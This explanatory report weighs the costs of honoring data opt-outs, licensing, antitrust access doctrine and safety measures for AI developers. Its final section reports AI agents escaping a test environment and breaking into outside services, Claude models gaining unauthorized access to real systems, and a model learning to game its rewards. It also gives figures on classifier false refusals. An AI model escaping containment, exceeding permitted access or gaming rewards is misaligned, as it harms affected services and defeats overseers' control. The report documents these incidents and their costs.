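The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, the team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it further, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. With those sites, it scored 63.0 instead of 61.4 on questions about biomedical research, and 46.9 instead of 44.5 on a mixed set of science and public-health questions. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, did not consistently improve scores in those subjects. Medicine had more data to lose. Among the fifty web domains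 that lost the most pages, the medical ones held about 10 billion tokens and the news ones about 1 billion.

These numbers probably understate the effect of requiring full consent. An opt-out covers a website but not copies of its articles elsewhere. Passages matching *New York Times* articles appeared in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and 0.267% after filtering, about three-quarters as often. Much of what remained was republished on sites that allow crawling. The compliant model was therefore trained on some work whose owner had refused permission. Removing every copy would take out more text, and perhaps more of the model's knowledge.

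### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can set a stricter rule and use only text whose owner has given everyone permission to use it, or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal and colleagues did this for the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, patents, old books, parliamentary debates and computer code. They rejected licenses that forbid commercial use and dropped whole collections where they could not trust the license label, because people often repost copyrighted work under a license they had no right to grant.

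They also transcribed more than a million YouTube videos whose creators had chosen an open license. The creators had given everyone permission to use the videos, but the company that hosts them does not allow rival AI developers to do so.

The fairest comparison used small models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained in the same way on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The Common Pile model scored higher than those trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text. It also scored higher on two sets of exam-style questions than a model trained on FineWeb, a good unlicensed web collection. The FineWeb model did better on most of the other tests, especially those about everyday situations. Public domain and openly licensed text includes a great deal of law and science, but fewer personal blogs and less chat about hobbies and sports. Restricting training to permitted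 data can therefore change what a model is good at, even when its average score looks good.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. They trained the first on 1 trillion tokens and compared it mainly with Llama 1 7B, MPT-7B and RedPajama-INCITE-7B, which were similar in size and training but used unlicensed text. It outperformed them on more than half of the tests and did particularly well at coding, though it again trailed on common sense. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 7B, OLMo and DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model.

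All of these rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved on to far more data. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about the same size as Comma but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and it did best on most of the tests. Kandpal and colleagues rightly say that this is not a fair comparison of data quality, but it does show where the strict rule starts to put developers at a disadvantage. To train the 2-trillion-token model, they went through the same mixture about twice, using some sources up to 16 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. A team with little compute may never run out of openly licensed text, but a team with a frontier budget would run out early, so the constraint holds developers back more as their compute grows.

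### Apertus at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The Swiss Apertus project applied the milder rule, honoring opt-outs, at a larger scale. The team checked the robots.txt files of the one million English-language domains and the one million other domains that supplied the most text. If it could not find a file, it treated the site as usable. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The remaining data was enough for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, many times more than the Comma models had.

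Apertus's developers also used a method called the Goldfish objective to keep the model from learning long passages word for word. It leaves out a small share of the tokens that the model would otherwise be trained to predict during pretraining. In tests, Apertus almost never reproduced book passages that had appeared up to 128 times in its training data. The exceptions were texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear across the web in slightly different forms.

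Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions against models whose makers release the weights but not the training data. The scores below are percentages. The first two rows are for base models, and the last is for post-trained models. The larger Llama is version 3.1 in the first two rows and 3.3 in the last.

| Test | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
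|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (average of six tests) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Coding and mathematics (average of six tests) | 44.2 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

Apertus is competitive in language understanding, and its smaller version also scores close to Llama on MMLU. The larger version scores more than ten points below Llama on MMLU, and both versions do badly in coding and mathematics.

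The opt-outs do not explain all of this. Unlike many competing models, Apertus had no extra training with automatically checked answers, which is known to improve mathematics and coding. About 40% of its pretraining text was in languages other than English, which left less English to learn from but helped in other languages, and the larger version had the best score of any model tested on a multilingual reasoning benchmark. The team also says it lacked time to work out how best to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, for larger models. OLMo 2 32B, whose makers publish their data, is less than half the size of the larger Apertus but beat it on MMLU by almost seven points. An 8% loss of English text seems unlikely to account for a gap that large.

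The results for the two sizes leave room for doubt, because the larger Apertus model improved on the smaller one by less than is typical in most model families. Poorly chosen training settings could explain this, but so could the missing data, if a large model can retain specialized text that a small one would forget.

### What small models can't show

Larger models memorize more and faster, as Fan and colleagues point out, so they may get more out of a rare medical paper or an out-of-print book. The small models in the first comparison scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so comparing them does not reveal much about the value of advanced texts to a more capable model. The team also said its models were too weak for a proper test of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where a gap might exist.

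Other considerations suggest a smaller gap at the frontier. Post-training matters more than it once did, and developers can write much of the data for it themselves or buy it with permission. A system that can search for current information also needs to memorize less of it, although website owners may refuse to let it search their sites too.

The supply of permitted text is also changing. The experiments use opt-outs from January 2025, and the number of sites that refuse AI crawlers had risen sharply since mid-2023. The boycott experiment suggests that losing access to news sites does a model little harm as long as other sites repeat their news. If those other sites also opt out, the model loses that protection.

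Current evidence supports a fairly confident claim that modest general-purpose models lose little by honoring opt-outs. For frontier models, the evidence is weaker. A frontier developer could probably honor opt-outs and remain useful to most customers, but nobody has published a matched pair of frontier-scale models that would show how much performance it would lose. A rule that allows only openly licensed text would be a much greater handicap, because the developer would run short of tokens long before it ran short of chips.

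### The price of taking books without permission

Whether using only permitted data is expensive depends on what rivals without that constraint pay. The clearest price comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors in California, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

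In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed uses, because it produced something very different from the originals. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic only replaced paper copies with digital ones. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and Anthropic settled rather than go to trial over damages for it.

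The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,110 each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic downloaded seven million copies, but the settlement excludes duplicates and works without a timely US copyright registration, among others. The price is about $214 per copy if all seven million are counted. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models, and the settlement covers only past conduct.

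The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully copies. For 482,000 works, the total could be anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid around four times the minimum and avoided the risk of damages that could have ruined it.

Licensing would have cost more per book than the settlement. In late 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to train on a title for three years, with the author and publisher splitting the money equally. At that rate, licensing the works in the settlement would have cost $2.4 billion. Buying and scanning one copy of each would have cost far less than either the settlement or licensing: under $10 million plus labor, assuming $20 per copy. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could then have trained on those copies legally.

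No developer could afford to license a whole training set at HarperCollins's price. Assuming about 130,000 tokens per book, the 15 trillion tokens Apertus was trained on would cost more than $570 billion. Other sellers charge less for bulk licenses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average day in the second quarter of 2026. A company of that size can afford many such licenses, but a university or a young start-up may not be able to afford one.

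When Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025, its revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the payment was worth more than three months of sales. The company could bear this because it had just raised $13 billion from investors. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in $1.5 billion about every twelve days. A penalty that arrives years after the data was useful is easy to pay if the company has grown in the meantime. A smaller developer that broke the same rule and did not grow could have gone bankrupt.

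Not all courts have agreed with Alsup. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favor of Meta, which had also used pirated books. But he said the authors who sued had lost because they made the wrong arguments, and that training without permission would often be illegal where a model could flood the market with competing work. Earlier in 2025, another federal judge had found that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a competing tool, though the tool did not generate text. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorized.

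If Chhabria's view prevails, buying and scanning a book will often no longer be enough to make training on it legal, and developers that license their data will have rivals with similar costs. If Alsup's view prevails, developers will still be able to legally buy and scan a paperback instead of paying $5,000 for a license, so those that insist on consent will be choosing to pay more.

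## Whether compute and data meet the legal test for an essential facility

A developer that can't get chips or data from their owner could ask a court to order the owner to share them under the essential facilities doctrine, which sometimes requires a dominant firm to give rivals access to an input they cannot do without. Courts have applied the doctrine, or rules close to it, to railways, ports, power lines and telephone networks. They treat it as a narrow exception to the general rule that a business may choose its customers, and most claims about compute and data would probably not qualify.

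### The American test

The usual statement of the test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court ruling about telephones. MCI carried long-distance calls between its own microwave towers, but it could reach customers only through local networks that AT&T controlled. AT&T refused some of the connections MCI needed. A plaintiff in MCI's position must prove four things:

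1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

MCI could not have laid millions of miles of cable to homes and offices, and AT&T gave no legitimate business or technical reason for its refusal. Citing an older case about a building for produce dealers, the judges accepted that an owner may have good reason to turn an applicant away, such as limited space or the applicant's unsound finances. Both exceptions could weaken a small AI developer's claim to scarce chips.

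The leading American case on refusals to deal is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company repeatedly demanded a bigger share of the proceeds, then canceled the ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the retail price. It offered no efficiency reason for doing so. The Court upheld a verdict against it because the jury could conclude that it was giving up short-run profits to damage a competitor in the long run. The Court did not need the essential facilities doctrine to decide the case.

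Nineteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made such cases much harder to win. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share parts of its local telephone network in New York with competitors. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, and regulators imposed penalties that included $10 million owed to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of the competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

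Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and had refused to sell its rival, even at retail price, something it already sold to the public. Verizon had done neither. Scalia also warned more generally that firms may invest less if they must share the results, that judges are ill suited to setting prices and terms, and that competitors who have to negotiate with each other may collude. The Supreme Court said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it, since the doctrine serves no purpose where access already exists. Some lower courts therefore still apply the four-part test, without the Supreme Court's approval.

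### The European test and *Android Auto*

The European Union's main precedent is *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through the only nationwide home-delivery network. In the essay collection *Essential Digital Facilities* (Competition Policy International, 2023), antitrust lawyer John Taladay sets out the conditions for finding a refusal of access unlawful. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and the input must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

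Bronner's claim to use its rival's delivery network failed because it could send its newspaper by post or sell it in shops and kiosks. The EU's Court of Justice added that the paper's small circulation didn't make the network indispensable. Bronner had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher about as large as its rival. By that reasoning, a university laboratory could not call a data center indispensable just because the university couldn't afford to build one. It would have to show that a developer of the owner's size couldn't build one either.

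The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, relaxed the rule for some digital platforms. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts smartphone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the resources needed to make a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

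Google's main defense, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), was that JuicePass could compete without Android Auto, and drivers were using the app more. The court held that because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own, refusing access could still be an abuse if access would make an app more attractive, even if the app could survive without it. A platform owner may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop the template within a reasonable time, and it may charge for the work. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*.

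### Chips, clouds, data and models

The American test gives the clearest checklist for AI. According to Taladay, proof of monopoly power in the United States typically starts with a market share above 70%, and courts almost never find monopoly power below 50%. One appeals court has also held that a facility is essential only if its owner could use it to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it.

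| Element | Advanced chips | Cloud capacity | Platform data | A rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a monopolist | Plausible for Nvidia | No, several large sellers | Only if the market is very narrow | No, several comparable models |
| No reasonable way to duplicate | Doubtful, since Google and Amazon design their own | Doubtful, since new sellers have entered | True of the data itself, but substitutes exist | No, rivals have built their own |
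| Denial to a competitor | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, in some cases | Partly, through limits on use |
| Feasible to share | Limited by the shortage | Limited by the shortage | Technically yes, but privacy is an obstacle | Usually, unless release is dangerous |

Cloud capacity has the weakest claim to being an essential facility. No cloud company has a majority of the market, and a few large sellers do not together count as a monopolist. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy from several suppliers.

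Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how much the lack of a monopoly matters. Suppose SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice, refused to renew even at full price, and kept renting similar chips to companies that don't compete with its own AI business. This would look much like *Aspen Skiing*, because SpaceX would be ending a profitable arrangement with a willing buyer for a product it already sells. Anthropic would still lose if it could rent chips from others, because SpaceX does not control the market for compute. SpaceX could also argue that it needed the chips to train its own models.

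Platform data comes closer to meeting the test because its owners do refuse access. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Google's rules forbid other developers to train on YouTube videos, and that Meta has refused to let Apple scrape Facebook for AI training. It is harder to show that the data is essential. Every platform is the only holder of its own data, so a court has to ask whether anything else would serve the same purpose. Several developers have built leading models without owning a large video site or social network, which suggests that neither is indispensable for general-purpose models. A company trying to build a video generator would have a stronger argument that YouTube's data is essential.

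hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which workers might leave their jobs. When LinkedIn tried to block it, hiQ sued, arguing among other things that LinkedIn was monopolizing the market for this kind of analysis. A federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claims in 2020, partly because hiQ had not adequately defined that market. A developer shut out of Facebook would similarly have to define a market in which Facebook posts had no good substitute, even though most pretraining text comes from elsewhere.

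*Android Auto* might help such a developer in Europe by removing the need to prove that the data was indispensable. But Google built YouTube for people to upload and watch videos, and a court could reasonably find that Google never opened the site to developers collecting training data. The EU's order that Google share search data rests on separate legislation, so it does not settle how far *Android Auto* extends.

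A rival's finished model is a weak candidate for now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier and sell access to them. Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If that happened, the leading model would resemble the local telephone network in *MCI*, and an essential-facility claim would be much stronger.

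Companies that sell access to their models may still restrict its use. Henderson and Lemley found that many forbid customers to train competing models on the output. They doubt that these terms are enforceable, because copyright probably does not protect the output, the terms bind only people who agreed to them, and antitrust law may void a clause that restricts competition. By late 2024, no model developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, though some had suspended accounts. A developer that ignores the terms therefore risks fairly little, and they mainly disadvantage developers scrupulous enough to comply. But if rivals can collect a company's outputs from public websites, it is hard to argue that the company is denying them access to an essential facility.

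### Could Nvidia's allocation of chips qualify?

Monopoly is easiest to argue for advanced chips. Nvidia's share of AI graphics processors is well above the usual American threshold for monopoly, though it would be lower if a court counted the accelerators that Google and Amazon design. Further up the supply chain, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML have even tighter control of their own markets, but the doctrine largely doesn't reach them because it covers refusals to deal with competitors, and neither company competes with AI developers. ASML's stake in the AI developer Mistral complicates this a little.

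Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, argues that Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave give it a reason to serve those companies first while chips are scarce, at the expense of small laboratories and nonprofit developers in particular. She says that excluding other customers could violate the essential facilities doctrine and, more directly, the rule in *Aspen Skiing*, but that there is no public evidence that Nvidia has excluded them.

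To prove denial, a plaintiff would need to show that Nvidia passed over its order while filling similar orders from companies Nvidia partly owned. Without such evidence the claim fails, because a year-long wait caused by a general chip shortage is not a refusal to supply. The comment in *MCI* about limited space supports this conclusion.

Even proof of favoritism might not be enough. After *Trinko*, Jing explains, the plaintiff must show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no reason except to harm competitors. This is hard to show during a shortage. A ski company can usually sell another lift ticket without turning anyone away, but when chips are short, Nvidia can supply one buyer only by turning away another. Suppose an independent developer and one partly owned by Nvidia each offer $40,000 for the last chip in stock. Nvidia earns $40,000 either way, so it gives up nothing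 by choosing its partner. If the independent developer offers $50,000 and Nvidia still sells to its partner for $40,000, it has given up $10,000, and a court could ask what it expected in return. Nvidia might answer that its stake gains value when its partner uses the chip well, whether or not competitors go without.

The argument is therefore sound in principle but hard to prove. The most useful evidence would be internal records of how Nvidia ranks its orders, or a long-standing customer that lost its supply after offering the full price. The Justice Department is instead asking whether customers got more chips if they also bought Nvidia's other products. Lawyers call this tying, and it may be easier to prove because the plaintiff need not establish a general duty to supply rivals. In the same 2023 collection, Erik Hovenkamp argues that platforms' refusals to deal often resemble tying more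 than the refusals in *Aspen Skiing* or *Trinko*. A ban on tying would stop Nvidia from making chip sales conditional on other purchases, but it would not guarantee any developer a supply of them.

### Why a careful developer has no special claim

Neither the American nor the European test considers how the excluded company behaves. A laboratory that spends months on safety tests would have the same right to chips as one that does none, because the law protects competition and treats both as competitors. In *MCI*, the Seventh Circuit said that courts applying a related antitrust rule consider only the effect on competition, not whether more competition is in the public interest. If a careful developer fails while five others continue to compete, a court may find no harm that antitrust law recognizes, even if the industry as a whole becomes less careful.

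A developer's own constraints can also weaken its case. A company that trains only on licensed text may need an archive that its rivals can replace with scraped web pages. The archive's owner would reply that substitutes exist and that the company has chosen not to use them. That reply would probably succeed under *Bronner*, where a less convenient substitute was enough to defeat the claim. A developer that delayed a model for safety testing would also struggle to blame its supplier for revenue lost during the delay.

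Safety can be a defense for a company that refuses access. Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor who wants to revive the doctrine, would let owners cite security, privacy or harmful content as grounds for refusal. His example is Apple and Google's removal of the social network Parler from their app stores in January 2021, which they justified by its poor moderation. Under *Android Auto*, an owner can also cite security, but only that of the platform itself.

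This defense could help a developer that holds back a dangerous model. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, an excluded competitor might in theory have demanded access. Anthropic could have cited the security risks that led it to limit the release. An American court would probably never have considered that defense, because Anthropic was not a monopolist. In Europe, the defense is less certain to cover danger to outsiders than danger to the platform. The doctrine is thus more likely to help a careful developer refuse access than obtain it.

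### Should courts revive the doctrine?

Guggenberger thinks American courts abandoned the doctrine for poor reasons. One was a theory, associated with the judge and scholar Robert Bork, that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once. On this theory, if Nvidia can already charge developers everything its chips are worth to them, it gains nothing by also taking over the market for models. Guggenberger replies that this holds only if the monopoly is complete, customers use the two products in fixed proportions, and the second market is perfectly competitive. AI meets these conditions poorly, because developers can use more or fewer chips to make a model and only a few companies sell frontier models.

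Guggenberger also observes that successful platforms often start open, to attract other companies, and close once they are dominant. He considers the worry about judicial mistakes one-sided because it leaves out cases in which courts wrongly allow an exclusion. Supervising access is difficult, but courts and agencies could acquire more technical expertise, and owners could still charge for what they share. *Trinko* is a serious obstacle to these arguments because, as *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) points out, it cast doubt on whether the doctrine was still viable.

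The best-known criticism is a 1989 article by Phillip Areeda, a Harvard antitrust scholar, who called the doctrine an epithet in need of limiting principles. He wanted courts to use it only in very exceptional cases, and to examine the owner's reasons before ordering access. Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, finds Areeda's limits too vague and goes further. A monopolization claim normally requires both market power and anticompetitive conduct, but the four elements in *MCI* do not separately require the refusal to be anticompetitive. Nachbar argues that a plaintiff who can show that it was can rely on ordinary law, so the doctrine matters only when the plaintiff can't explain what was wrong with the refusal. He would keep compulsory access as a remedy for proven violations.

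Guggenberger is more convincing about motives, since a company that both supplies chips and invests in models could gain by excluding rivals. But this argument gives AI developers limited help, because most of their claims fail for lack of a monopolist or a refusal to grant access, and a Supreme Court more open to the essential facilities doctrine would not change those facts. Reviving the doctrine would matter most for platform data, where the owners do refuse access, and for chips if evidence of favoritism appeared.

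Nachbar's practical objection is particularly strong for chips. He argues that compulsory access works only when both the need for it and the thing to be shared stay fairly stable. American regulators spent years defining how other services could connect to AT&T's telephone network, which changed slowly. New generations of chips arrive so often that an order to share one could be out of date before the appeals were over. A court dividing up scarce chips would also have to decide how many each developer should get, of which type, at what price and by what date. Areeda thought a judge should not order access at all if it would require that kind of day-to-day control.

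## What safety measures cost a developer

No court is likely to order anyone to supply a careful developer, so the developer must meet its safety constraints with the compute, staff and money it already has. The constraints burden it in five ways: it runs safeguards on models in use, its models lose ability in safety training, it leaves hazardous material out of the training data, it takes more time, and it turns away revenue. The first three are now fairly small burdens for a skilled developer. The extra time is probably the largest burden, and no developer has fully estimated its cost.

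### Screening and monitoring models in use

Developers screen requests to a deployed model and its answers, usually with classifiers, which are smaller programs trained to spot dangerous content. Classifiers use compute and sometimes block harmless requests. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that an early set, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model and raised refusals by 0.38% of real users' traffic. A year later it reported that a redesigned set added about 1% and refused about 0.05% of requests. The new design saves compute by checking in stages. A test that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that uses more.

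One refusal in 2,000 hardly matters in a chat, but it can matter to an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and the classifiers have an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly stopping each one. Their chance of interrupting the task at least once is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. Real errors cluster in certain subjects, so most customers would see fewer interruptions than this and a few would see many more.

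Cybersecurity safeguards can block legitimate work because looking for a flaw in order to fix it resembles looking for one to exploit. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published before it released its Astra model, OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for companies using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run, but did not say how often it expected the safeguards to be wrong.

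Monitoring models inside the laboratory takes compute too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than adjust their weights. The system covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it covers all internal tool use.

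The 20% applies only to the compute OpenAI uses for monitored inference. If a share *m* of a developer's compute goes to monitored inference, monitoring raises its total compute bill by a fraction 0.2*m*, or 5% when *m* is a quarter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI is absorbing this expense, although it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

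### Does safety training make models less able?

Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call any resulting loss of ability the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained the model on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal follows each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before the refusal. The team then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to a separate set of harmful questions.

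| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Reasoning model trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On a second model, derived from DeepSeek's R1, SafeChain lowered the science test score by just one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the developer's loss was in the model's ability.

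These methods were crude: the team added safety training as a separate last stage, with no reasoning problems mixed in, and five passes over short, fixed thoughts may well have taught the model to stop thinking at length. Later researchers have tried to avoid the loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods then available reduced the loss but still left a slight one.

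In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported no loss of general reasoning at all. Their method works on the gradient, the list of numbers that tells a training algorithm which way to adjust the weights. Call the safety gradient *g*ₛ and the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ. If their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, a step toward safety is also a step away from good reasoning. In that case the algorithm replaces the safety gradient with

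*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ,

which removes only the part that works against reasoning. For example, if *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and *g*ₛ = (−3, 4), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The model no longer moves backward on reasoning, and it keeps four-fifths of the original safety step. To keep as much of that step as possible, the method also favors reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

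Sun and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and found better safety and fewer wrongful refusals than with earlier methods. The mathematical guarantee that reasoning is preserved holds only when the steps are small, and only for the kinds of reasoning that the developer includes in the training mix. Even so, the heavy losses in *Safety Tax* look more like a result of poor safety training than an unavoidable effect of safety training. Frontier developers rarely publish scores from before and after safety training, so their losses are unknown.

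### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also remove hazardous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for open-weight models, whose users can strip out refusals added later. The researchers filtered out text related to biological weapons and pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, which limits the protection for systems that search the web.

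The word "unrelated" matters because text about how viruses spread can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, so a broad filter would probably make a model worse at ordinary biology. In the compliance-gap experiments in the data section, the clearest loss was in medicine, similarly because specialized text has few substitutes. A developer that sells to drug companies would therefore lose more from this measure than one that sells coding tools.

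Mistakes are also expensive to correct. A developer can retrain a faulty classifier in days, but it must also train the model further on the missing text if the classifier removed too much, and may have to repeat pretraining if the classifier removed too little. Small teams that start from another developer's finished model cannot use the method.

### Delayed releases and halted training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its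 largest planned run longer, until August 28. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

OpenAI separately slowed the release of Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. In early August, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which its own rules called for a pause in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

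OpenAI said its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Outside experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic was spending about $60 million a day on compute in the second quarter, so the investigation was a minor expense for a company of that size. The delays must have cost far more. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work. That postponed a large source of money for chips.

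Some of the delay is now routine. OpenAI writes what its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough to take. Altman said the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

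In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that it and OpenAI might end up on different release schedules. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped part of its training too. Its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organizations. For several weeks, Anthropic paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which unreleased models practice tasks. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own. By August 31, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review.

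Anthropic had already given up time that year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and fixed those before using them again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped work on most new features. It has not put a monetary figure on any of this, and a full estimate would have to include what those engineers would otherwise have built, which nobody knows.

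The longest halt came in late November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop stronger ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research continues and that Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

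Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. They may have thought it lowered the risk of a costly accident, or that a six-week delay would do Anthropic little harm.

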